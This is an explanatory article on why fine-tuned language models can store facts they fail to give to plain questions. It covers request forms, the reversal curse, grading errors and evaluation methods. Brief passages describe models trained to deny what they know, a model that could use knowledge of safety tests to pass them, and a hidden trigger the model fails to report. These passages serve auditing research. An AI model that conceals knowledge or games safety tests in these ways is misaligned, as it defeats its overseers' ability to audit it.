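# Knowledge that fine-tuned language models hold but plain questions miss, and the prompts that bring it out

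## What it means for a fine-tuned model to know something it does not say

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by training it on a very large collection of writing. They or their customers often train it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can put new facts into a model. Checking for them is harder than it seems, because the model may state a new fact in one setting and then give a wrong answer, or none, to a short, direct question about it.

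Researchers mostly use words like "know" and "believe" to describe what a model does, without claiming anything about whether it has an inner life. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) write that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it does. But a model's behaviour differs from one setting to the next, so researchers must decide which behaviour counts before they can say whether it knows something.

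### How a model predicts text, and what fine-tuning changes

*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that a language model receives a prompt, calculates what is most likely to come next and produces an output. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has billions of them. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the actual next token in existing text and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

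Fine-tuning runs the same kind of procedure on new material. If an example consists of a prompt x and a target text y, training looks for weights that make the following sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The formula rewards the model for giving each target token a high probability after the particular text that precedes it. It has no term for later questions that are worded differently.

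Fine-tuning can use several kinds of material. One method, usually called synthetic document fine-tuning, imitates pre-training by training the model on documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), generates ideas for specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web texts, because without these two steps the fine-tuned model tends to mention the fact when answering unrelated questions.

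Question-answer pairs are laid out as a chat, in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the fact. Documents are easy to convert into this layout. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of how Anthropic trains its Claude models to behave well, by having a model write a question for each document, with the document as the answer. They still favour documents for teaching knowledge. The reason they suggest is that pre-training has already taught the model to take in information from documents, whereas chat examples might also teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked such questions.

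A model can learn a fact about itself from examples of behaviour that never state the fact. For instance, someone can fine-tune a model on insecure computer programs without including any sentence that calls them insecure. The model may still be able to state what it learned. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model trained this way described its own code as insecure.

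Whatever the material, a developer must also choose how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them, and every fully fine-tuned copy is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 4. The model then computes with

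W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the add-on. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size that occurs in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers and LoRA with r = 4 adjusts about 98,000. B starts out as all zeros, so the add-on has no effect until training changes it. Afterwards the developer can add it into W₀ for good, and the merged model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one. The developer can also take it out again. That is handy for anyone who tests what a model has learned, because the model without the add-on can serve as a control: it shows how the same prompts turn out when nobody has taught the fact.

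### A capital that the model gives and then misses

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "The capital of Drovania is Pelsk." Neither place exists, so pre-training cannot have supplied the answer. The developer types the unfinished sentence "The capital of Drovania is", and the model continues with "Pelsk". The developer then asks "What is the capital of Drovania?", and the model names another city or replies that it has no record of the country.

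A person would treat the two requests as the same, but the model receives different strings of tokens, and training made "Pelsk" probable after one of them. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) opens with a case much like this one and calls the different ways of asking for a fact "request forms". The question in the example is a plain question, meaning a short, direct one that the model answers without examples, written reasoning or surrounding text. Jang and colleagues note that such a failure is ambiguous on its own, because the model may have learned the fact only weakly, or may have learned it well but be unable to retrieve it from the second request form.

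Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate these possibilities with two definitions. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting that closely resembles the text in which the fact appeared. It knows the fact if it passes every question in a set that varies the phrasing and covers both directions (from country to capital and from capital to country). It passes a question when more than half of its gradable answers are right. By this standard, the model in the example encodes the capital of Drovania but does not know it. The bar for knowing is high, and plenty of people would fail it on facts they would say they know. The distinction is still useful because plain questions can miss a fact that the model encodes.

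### Four explanations of a wrong answer

At least four different things can lie behind the wrong answer about Drovania, and they call for different repairs.

The model may never have learned the fact, perhaps because the training was too short or the documents were too few or too similar. Calderon and colleagues compare this case to an empty shelf. No prompt can bring out a fact the model never learned, so the remedy is more training or better training material.

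Alternatively, the fact is in the weights, but this request does not bring it out. An evaluator should then reword the request, let the model write out some reasoning before it answers, or approach the subject from another side. A developer who needs the plain question to work can go back to the training data and present facts in several request forms, rather than repeat the old sentence more often, since the model has already stored the fact.

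A third possibility is that the model retrieves the fact but has learned in training to deny knowing it. Researchers build such models to practise finding out what a model conceals. Rewording the question is of limited use, since the model may deny knowing the fact each time. A request that the trained denial does not cover might work, such as giving the model the opening lines of a letter home from a clerk in the Drovanian parliament and asking it to continue.

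Finally, the model may have given the right answer and the grader may have missed it. Evaluators who collect thousands of answers usually leave the marking to a program that looks for an exact match or to a second language model that compares each answer with the correct one. If the correct answer is listed as "Pelsk", an exact-match program will reject "The government sits in Pelsk." Some answers are neither fully right nor wrong, such as one that names the correct province but leaves out the city. Calderon and colleagues therefore give their grader four labels: correct, incorrect, partially correct (right, but at a different level of detail) and other, for answers that make no attempt or that the grader cannot verify. Only answers labelled correct or incorrect count toward their scores. To fix grading errors, someone has to read a sample of the answers and correct the marking rules; the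 model and the prompt can stay the same.

The wording of an answer seldom reveals which explanation applies. One would expect "I have no record of a country called Drovania" from a model that learned nothing, but also from one whose knowledge the question fails to reach or one trained to deny what it knows. A marking error is the easiest of the four to rule out, so it makes sense to check for it first.

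### Facts from training and facts in the prompt

If the evaluator pastes the sentence about Pelsk into the prompt and then asks for the capital, nearly any current model will answer correctly, because it can copy the answer from the prompt. Testing what the model learned from fine-tuning requires a prompt that leaves out the fact, so that the model has to supply it from its weights.

Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, where "context" means the text the model has before it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines it as recalling facts learned in training and using them at test time, although the prompt does not directly relate to them. The paper's experiments with invented chatbots made the ability a research subject. It distinguishes the ability from instruction-following and memorisation, which can produce the same reply. For example, one of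 the chatbots, Pangolin, answers in German. A model that replies in German because the prompt tells it to is following instructions. If its training data contained that very prompt with a German reply, it may be replying from memory. It is reasoning out of context if it replies in German by using a statement in a training document that Pangolin answers in German, with no example to imitate.

Owain Evans, a co-author of that paper, explains the contrast in the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* with an example from logic. The premises are "A implies B" and "A", and the question is whether B is true. The task is trivial when both premises are in the prompt. In the other case, each premise is a separate training document, the model is fine-tuned until it can reproduce both, and the prompt contains only the question. The model then has to find the two premises and combine them without being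 allowed to write out any steps. For Drovania, the second document might state that Pelsk lies on the river Orm, and the question would be which river runs through the Drovanian capital. Evans describes two ways a model could do this. It could retrieve the premises one after another while it computes the answer, or training could already have combined them, so that the model only needs to retrieve the conclusion.

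Evans and Berglund and colleagues do not apply the term when a model writes out its reasoning, while others apply it to any use of facts that appear in training but not in the prompt. The difference matters in practice because once a model has written "the capital of Drovania is Pelsk" in its reasoning, the fact is in the context, and the rest of the task is as easy as if the evaluator had put it in the prompt.

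A fact in the prompt, unlike one in the weights, is gone when the conversation ends, and the model may treat it as something the user told it. Sutradhar and Roger try to make models accept facts from the prompt as their own, so they count an answer as a failure if it agrees with the fact but cites the prompt as the source.

### Stating, recognising and acting on a fact

To answer a plain question, the model has to produce "Pelsk" unaided, which psychologists would call recall. Recognising the answer is less demanding, because the evaluator lists four cities and the model only has to prefer the right one to the others. A model that knows nothing will still be right about a quarter of the time.

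Acting on the fact means using it in a task that does not ask for it. For example, a user might ask for a travel plan for an ambassador taking up a post in Drovania, and the model would book the flight to Pelsk. Slocum and colleagues design tests of this kind around the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the true figure is 350 °F). They have the model write code for a smart oven, ask it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and ask it for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. They reason that a model that really held the belief would apply it in such tasks as well as repeat it when asked.

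There is no good reason to treat any one of these as the true test of knowledge, because a model can recite a sentence without being able to use it, or plan the ambassador's journey correctly and then fail the question about the capital. Each kind of evidence also has a weakness. A correct choice among four may be luck, and the model may choose Pelsk for the flight only because its training data mentioned no other Drovanian city. An evaluator who reports that a model "knows" something should say which of the three the test measured.

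### Who needs the answer

People who teach a model new facts may mistake a missed question for failed training, and spend money on more training when a different request would have brought the fact out. They may also overestimate what the training achieved. Kutasov and colleagues, who train Claude on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's description of the character Claude should have), warn that a model may memorise such a text without internalising it.

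People who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon, want it to answer wrongly, so they can easily accept a wrong answer too soon as evidence that the knowledge is gone. One technique that Sutradhar and Roger mention trains the model on plausible falsehoods in place of the dangerous facts. Afterwards, the model would answer a plain question with the falsehood whether the fact had been removed or was still there and could be reached by another prompt.

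Auditors examine a model before its release for knowledge or habits that its developer did not intend or did not notice. Berglund and colleagues were concerned in particular with knowledge of the safety tests themselves, which a model could pick up from published papers and use to pass those tests without ever mentioning them. Auditing is harder than teaching a model a fact or removing one. Someone who teaches a fact has the training text and can try the exact sentence, and someone who removes a fact at least knows what answer to look for. An auditor often has neither the text nor the answer, and so has to work out what to ask as well.

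## Why a fact learned in one wording can fail in another

A fine-tuned model may complete "The capital of Drovania is" correctly but fail when the request is worded differently. After ordinary fine-tuning, researchers can't tell whether the model learned the fact weakly or failed to retrieve it, because it learned the fact and the wording from the same sentences. Jang and colleagues varied the two separately in an experiment published in October 2026. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn a fact firmly and still fail to retrieve it in response to a reasonable request, and they also show part of the mechanism. Other researchers had noticed this failure years earlier and explained it differently, and not all of their explanations fit the new result.

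### Two models that learn the same facts after different practice

Jang and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-410M, a small research model with 410 million weights, and invented 2,000 countries with capitals. They used half of the country-capital pairs for practice and the other half as the target facts, which the models would have to retrieve later.

In the first stage, request-form training, Jang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the practice facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another copy on the same facts in five request forms: the statement, a label with a colon ("Capital of A: B."), a question followed by its answer, a short exchange between a user and an assistant, and a command ("Name the capital of A: B."). Both copies got the same amount of text, so their training differed only in the variety of forms. They call the copies the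 statement-only model and the five-form model.

Both copies then received identical training on the target facts. Each fact appeared about eleven times, always as a statement, among sentences from Wikipedia. Neither copy had been trained on these facts before, so if one later retrieves them better, the earlier practice must be the reason.

Jang and colleagues tested the models on 300 target facts, using eight forms of prompt. Only one form, the unfinished statement, had appeared in training. The table shows the share of facts for which each model continued with the right capital, averaged over eight training runs.

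| Request form | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" (trained sentence) | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| "The capital city of X is" | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| "X's capital is" | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.024 | 0.993 |
| "X capital:" | 0.000 | 0.227 |
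| "- Capital of X:" (list form) | 0.000 | 0.977 |

The two models do equally well on the trained sentence, and Jang and colleagues found no detectable difference in the probability they assigned to the right answer there. The statement-only model never produced the capital on the list form, while the five-form model nearly always did. But both models struggled with "X's capital is", and the five-form model did slightly worse on one paraphrase. None of the eight test forms is a question, so applying the result to plain questions is an inference, though a natural one.

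Longer training did not improve the statement-only model's score on the list form. Jang and colleagues gave the model four times as many training steps on the target facts, 4,800 instead of 1,200, and its score stayed at 0.000 in every run. A slower run with smaller weight updates had the same result.

Practice with other request forms helped even when its content was useless. When every practice country was paired with another country's capital, the average score on the list form and "The capital of X:" still rose from 0.012 to 0.681. Practice on currencies instead of capitals raised it to 0.944. When Jang and colleagues wrote just 5% of the target facts in the five forms, the model retrieved 38% of the remaining facts through the list form, although it had read those only as statements. When they wrote the same 5% as reworded statements, it retrieved 0.3%. Rewording sentences may therefore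 add the wrong kind of variety to training data.

The score depended mostly on how the request ended. Ending the list entry in "is" instead of a colon raised the statement-only model's score from 0.000 to 0.948. Across sixteen forms of the request, the average score rose from 0.02 to 0.97 as the number of final tokens shared with the trained sentence increased from one to four. "For X, the capital is" means the same as the trained sentence and uses almost the same words, but it scored 0.022. Adding an unrelated thirty-token passage before the request had almost no effect.

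### The state just before the answer

Given these results, the natural place to look for a cause was the last position before the answer. A language model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. Each layer of the model in turn revises these states, passing information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position. Jang and colleagues call the hidden state immediately before the answer the context state.

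One experiment tested the role of the context state by swapping it between prompts. When the statement-only model was given a list-form request, replacing its context state at an early layer with the one the same model computes for the trained sentence raised the score from 0.000 to 0.963. The prompt and the weights did not change. The opposite swap, which put the list form's state into the trained sentence, lowered the score from 0.997 to 0.023. A random state of the same size restored nothing, and neither did a swap at the country's name.

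The transplanted state seems to determine what kind of fact later layers retrieve, and they then find the capital using the country's name, which is still in the prompt. The state doesn't need to contain the answer. One from a sentence about a different country worked almost as well (0.951), as did one from a sentence about a currency (0.946), and neither can contain the capital in question. The word "is" alone doesn't explain the effect either. A state from "The weather today is" restored 73% of the facts at the fourth layer but only 2% at the sixth, where states from sentences about other countries still restored 70% or more.

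Most of the effect comes from a single direction, that is, one fixed pattern of changes to the numbers in the state. Jang and colleagues computed it from a pair of prompts that do not mention capitals at all:

u = state("The value of X is") − state("The value of X:")

Adding u, suitably scaled, to the context state of the list form raised the score from 0.000 to 0.921. A direction from a model trained on birth years worked nearly as well for capitals (0.910), and a direction from a model trained on capitals also worked for birth years.

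Their last intervention took place during learning. The model again read the target facts as ordinary statements, but for each sentence the researchers moved the context state towards the one that another request form produces. For a request form f, the shift was

d = average state(f) − average state(statement)

and they calculated it from the practice facts. They chose f at random from the list, label and question forms, or left the state alone. After training they stopped interfering and tested the model normally. On "The capital of X:", a form that they had not used to compute the shifts, the score was 0.943, against 0.024 without the shift and 0.100 with a random shift of the same size. The model had read exactly the same sentences each time. Presumably it had learned to give the answer from several kinds of state instead of one, which would also explain why practice with other forms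 helps: the five-form model's context states for the list form and for the statement were much more alike.

### How far the result reaches

The experiments used small models and invented facts in very uniform sentences. The pattern held in Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the statement-only model scored 0.040 and 0.048 on the list form and the five-form model scored 0.997. It also held when the researchers taught the target facts with LoRA, the low-rank add-on. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 0.603 on the list form without any special practice. The direction also mattered less in Qwen, where putting the list form's state into the trained sentence lowered the score only from 0.999 to 0.550.

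Qwen is about as large as the bigger Pythia model, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Jang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what a model learned about a request form in pre-training. A large chat model has been trained on many questions and answers, so it would probably resemble Qwen more than Pythia, but how much of the gap remains in such models is an open question. Jang and colleagues also say that the context state does not explain every failure to retrieve a fact.

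### Earlier accounts: storing, extracting and manipulating knowledge

In 2023, when a model failed to recall a fact in a new wording, researchers usually suspected the way it had stored the fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them with the same questions about the other half. A model trained on one biography per person, always with the sentences in the same order, could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Training on five biographies per person, with different wording and shuffled sentences, raised this to 96.6%.

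To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the facts off the model's hidden states at successive points in a biography, a method called probing. With one biography per person, the classifier could name the employer in only about 2% of cases until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked Meta to the combination of birth date, university and subject rather than to the name Anya Briar Forger. A question that gives only her name therefore lacks the information the model needs to recall her employer. With varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts as soon as the name had appeared. The birth date, which always came directly after the name, was the one fact that the model trained on one biography per person could often give when asked (33%).

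This fault is unlikely to explain the failure of Jang and colleagues' statement-only model, because "The capital of X is Y" has nothing between the country and the capital that could replace the country as the cue. The two studies' results are more alike in another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, which mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training instead of saving them for later. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Early training on questions about some people had made facts about others available to the model.

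In a companion part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models could draw conclusions from facts they stored well and could state. Models that gave a person's full birth date struggled to give the year alone. Even after training on 25,000 such questions, they failed to say whether someone was born in an even-numbered month unless they wrote down the month first. They did barely better than chance when comparing two people on an attribute with 100 possible values. GPT-4 failed on similar questions about celebrities at the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence of what a current one can do, but they do establish that a model can be able to extract a fact without being able to compute with it.

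### Words that occur together and facts that connect them

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argued that plain statements teach the wrong thing. From "The capital city of France is Paris" a model can learn that "Paris" tends to appear near "France" and "capital", which is enough to predict the word but falls short of the fact. They proposed two measures to tell these apart:

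comparison ratio = P(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / P(London | "The capital city of France is")

negation ratio = P(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / P(Paris | "The capital city of France is not")

A model that has learned only which words occur together will have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1, since it assigns "Paris" about the same probability whether or not the sentence contains "not". Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in models they had fine-tuned on invented facts, each stated directly in ten different ways.

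They also wrote a version of the training text that never states the facts outright. A passage might assign a colour to each of London, Paris and Rome, then say that the capital of France has the colour of Paris. "France" and "Paris" occur together no more often than "France" and "Rome", so the model has to work out the connection. The table shows how Google's Gemma 7B did after training on each version. All figures are percentages, and each prompt included five worked examples.

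| Training text | Simple question | Multiple choice | Reversed question | Indirect reasoning | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 100 | 53.1 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| Indirect references | 95.0 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 81.2 |

Here the shallowly trained model passes only the simple question, so an evaluator who relied on that test would overestimate what the model had learned. Most work on this subject is about underestimating it. The two kinds of training also changed different parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues reset the fine-tuned weights to their original values layer by layer. They found that answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers after training on direct statements, and on the lowest third of the layers after training on indirect references. Multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third in both cases.

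Co-occurrence, though, is a poor explanation of the failures that Jang and colleagues found. "The capital of X:" contains the word "capital" and the name of the country, so a model that had merely associated these words with Y should have produced Y. The statement-only model did so for 2.4% of the facts. What it had learned depended on the form of the sentence as well as its words.

### The reversal curse

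The best-known failure of this kind occurs when a prompt reverses the order in which the model learned a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, each in one order only. After training on sentences like "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest model named the right person for 96.7% of new prompts that gave the description. When the prompt gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. The model also failed when it had learned a fact with the name first and the prompt gave the description, assigning the correct name no more probability than a random one.

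Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to get models to reverse the facts they had learned. They added thirty paraphrases of each fact, which had helped in the earlier experiments with invented chatbots. They included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible, and they tried a larger dataset, other models and a question-and-answer layout. None of these changes worked, although the models easily reversed a fact when the prompt contained it. They found a similar gap in GPT-4, which could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. That comparison is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which orders occurred in GPT-4's training data.

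The training objective helps explain this failure. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a model that predicts text from left to right learns from "A is B" to predict B after A. The reversed question requires it to predict A after B, which the training sentence does not directly make more likely. To supply the missing direction, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

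More recent work shows that the curse is not absolute. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and raised a one-billion-weight model from near zero to about 50% on reversed questions. They also proved a result for a model with a single layer, on the assumption that it represents "husband" and "wife" as opposite directions. Write s(a) for the score that the model gives to candidate a when it has to name Bob's wife. After training on forward facts alone,

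s(Alice) − s(any other wife) = 0

so the model has no preference. With the added sentences the difference is positive. Roughly speaking, training favours the simplest table of weights that fits the data, and once the table has to map every name to itself as well as Alice to Bob, the simplest one also maps Bob back to Alice.

A correct answer to a reversed question doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned one fact it can read both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models that learn by filling in hidden words, a training method that allows reversal. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on every dataset where they ran this test. In the models that succeeded, the internal state for a fact was still far from the state for its reversal, and a simple classifier could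 not reliably tell such pairs from pairs of separate facts. The model seems to store two entries, though the researchers acknowledge that the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them.

When a model failed on the list form, Jang and colleagues could bring out the missing capital by changing one internal state. With the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues found no trace of the right name after one-way training, even in the probabilities, so rewording the reversed question is unlikely to help an evaluator. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models could almost never name a person from the facts in the biography, whatever the prompt, unless the training data had already put those facts before the name.

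### Opening up facts learned by rote

If a model has memorised a fact in one rigid form, later training can sometimes make it available in others. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to memorise pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned it briefly on some of the pairs using a real question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", and tested whether it could answer that question for the rest.

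With fifty pairs and one question wording, the model gave the right name 76% of the time when asked in wordings it had never seen. For the authorship relation, a single pair and a single wording were enough to reach about 75%. The ability carried over to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and the model did not start giving the memorised names in reply to unrelated questions. Accuracy on reversed questions also improved somewhat, from 0 to 26% for the relation "mother".

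The brief fine-tuning worked better when the model had first made more passes through the pairs. With three passes before the fine-tuning, the model answered 35% of the newly worded questions about authorship, and with twenty it answered 98%. By contrast, four times more training did nothing for the list form. The two results are consistent if repetition strengthens the stored pair but doesn't teach the model a new way to retrieve it, which Wu and colleagues supplied separately.

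Their method is limited as a test of what a model knows, because the later stage of training can teach the model a false meaning for the memorised pairing. Wu and colleagues retrained models so that, when asked whom a person was abusing, they gave the name they had memorised for that person under a harmless relation. A correct answer after such training shows that the model had stored the two names together, but not that it had stored the relation between them.

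### Fine-tuning that works like one fixed vector

All of these accounts concern facts that a model has read in some form. Fine-tuning can also work through examples that state nothing, as with the insecure programs. For some of these cases, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, proposed a strikingly simple explanation. In general, what a LoRA add-on contributes depends on the state h that it receives. They found that in practice it often comes close to

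new state = h + c·v

where v is the same vector, a fixed list of numbers, whatever the text, and only its strength c varies. Researchers call v a steering vector because adding it pushes the model towards some general concept.

In one task, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the riskier of two options, or the safer one, without ever using those labels. Afterwards the model could state its preference. They recorded what the add-on trained during fine-tuning contributed at twenty positions in a training example and at twenty in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all forty contributions lay along the same line. When they discarded the add-on and trained a single vector instead, the vector did at least as well. In a model trained to play safe, the vector extracted from the add-on pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". They hypothesise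 that the original model already represents the concept internally, that many of its abilities draw on this representation, and that fine-tuning only pushes the model towards it.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to insecure code and to a game in which the model tries to make the user say a certain word. With the smallest possible LoRA add-on in a single layer, the model trained on insecure code described itself correctly in 85% of its answers. Training a single vector instead of the LoRA raised this to 87%. The vectors for risk-taking and insecure code had almost nothing in common, so there was no sign that both relied on a general self-knowledge.

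If this account is right, fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without giving it any statement about the change to retrieve. When such a model answers that it prefers risk, the push that changed its choices is also changing what it says about itself, so it is not recalling a sentence. But a model's behavior can also change without a matching change in what it says about itself. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind but was poor at reporting that it had a trigger. An evaluator who only asked the model about itself would have missed what it had learned.

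This account does not explain how a model learns the capitals of a thousand countries, because a vector that is the same for every country cannot contain a different answer for each. The model must store the pairs of countries and capitals in some other way. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, a fixed direction determines whether the model can reach facts that it has stored elsewhere, whereas in those of Wang and colleagues, the model learned the fixed direction itself.

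### Where the accounts agree and where they compete

All the work on stated facts suggests that a model that can finish its training sentence may still be unable to use the fact in other ways, and that more copies of the same sentence do not fix this on their own. Varied training data helps if it gives the model practice at what the later request will need. Shuffled biographies help a model find a fact from a name, and practice with lists and labels helps it answer requests that use them, but thirty paraphrases that state a fact in the same order do not help with the reverse order.

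Explanations differ on whether the fault lies in what the model stored or in how it retrieves it. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning, however extensive, may never make a fact extractable if the model memorised it word for word. Wu and colleagues made memorised facts extractable by fine-tuning with one example. Their model had already been through ordinary pre-training, while Allen-Zhu and Li's was trained only on biographies. Wu and colleagues' memorised pairs also had no other facts between the two names. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and neither study separates them.

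The swaps by Jang and colleagues show that the fact was stored in their case, because it came out with the weights unchanged. For one-way facts and the shallow learning that Zhang and colleagues describe, the evidence suggests that something is missing from storage, so a better prompt can help less. Wrong answers may also have other causes. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined facts that a model got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards, and found that most of the failures were answers in the wrong format or of the wrong length, with no clearly wrong name in them.

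## Checking that the fact was learned at all

When a fine-tuned model fails a question, it may not have learned the fact. An evaluator should therefore show that the model learned the fact before calling it hidden. The table lists six ways to do this, roughly from least to most demanding. All of them require the evaluator to know the right answer, so an auditor can use them only to test for a fact they already suspect the model learned.

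| Check | Access needed | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the training sentence | Prompts | The model can reproduce the fact in its original wording |
| Asking with the source text in front | Prompts | The model can supply the fact when the original text leads up to it |
| Multiple choice | Prompts | The model prefers the right answer to the alternatives on the list |
| Probability of the right answer | Token probabilities | The right answer is a strong candidate, even if the model never gives it |
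| Repeated sampling | Prompts, and a budget for many answers | The model can produce the answer at least occasionally |
| Probe of internal states | Weights | The model's hidden states contain information that separates the right answer from wrong ones |

### Reading the wrong answers first

Some apparent failures disappear when someone reads the answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* gives an idea of how many. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four-option medical exam questions, with target replies that gave the right option and an explanation. The model's score on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, then fell from 65.03% to 43.95%. Judging by the score alone, medical training appeared to have erased about a third of the model's trivia knowledge.

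But the score came from exact matching, which can reject a right answer. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the medical training and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the answer was too long or in the wrong format. One answer started correctly but continued into an explanation, presumably a habit the model had picked up from the medical examples. When the researchers put four worked examples before each question, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly. That is more than the share of format problems, so the worked examples must have fixed some other failures too. Multiple-choice scores on the same facts had hardly changed.

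This study concerns knowledge that the model gained in pre-training and that fine-tuning obscured. It is not evidence that facts taught by fine-tuning become obscured in the same way. The risk of marking errors is similar, though, because a model fine-tuned on news articles may well answer a short question with a paragraph.

Using a language model as the grader removes most of these errors. Calderon and colleagues had two models grade the same 4,160 answers, and the models agreed on 98.2%. They disagreed over cases like "Kasur" for "Kasur District". An error rate of one or two in a hundred has little effect on a comparison between scores of 65% and 44%, but it could account for the whole result when a model is reported to have given the right answer twice in a hundred attempts. In that case, someone should read those two answers.

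### Completing the training text

The simplest test of the fact itself is to give the model a text it was trained on, stop just before the answer and see how it continues. Calderon and colleagues base their definition of an encoded fact on tests like this. They draw eight answers to each question q and compute a grade:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A question with three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four that cannot be graded either way gets 3/4 = 0.75. In this notation, their two definitions are:

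- encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one training-like task
- known: g(q) > 0.5 for every question about the fact

One correct answer is enough to show that a model has encoded a fact, because it could hardly reproduce an unguessable fact that it never stored. To count as knowing the fact, the model must answer every question about it correctly, because people who rely on the model will ask in their own words.

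One of the facts Calderon and colleagues use is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group. In the completion task, the model receives the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off after the word "bassist". In the other training-like task, it receives the same passage with the unfinished last sentence replaced by a question asking for the bassist's name. They include this version because chat models are trained to answer questions, and may continue a text plausibly without stating the fact. The passage must not contain the answer, and the model must answer without reasoning first, because reasoning might let it work out a fact that it had not stored.

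A pass is strong evidence that the model has stored the fact, provided the passage does not give the answer away. The evaluator can check this by running the same prompt on a control model that was not trained on the fact. A pass is not evidence that the model understands the fact, because a model that had only learned the text by rote, as with the name pairs joined by a meaningless token, would do just as well.

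### Encoding and recall in thirteen models

Calderon and colleagues applied these definitions in WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact comes with ten tasks: the two training-like ones, four questions that test knowledge, and a multiple-choice version of each question. Two of the questions ask for the entity that comes later in the article, and two ask for the earlier one. Each pair has one question worded like the article and one worded more naturally. A language model wrote the questions and used web searches to help discard any with more than one acceptable answer. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking (any reasoning that a model writes before it answers) and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table shows the results for five of the models, as percentages of the facts.

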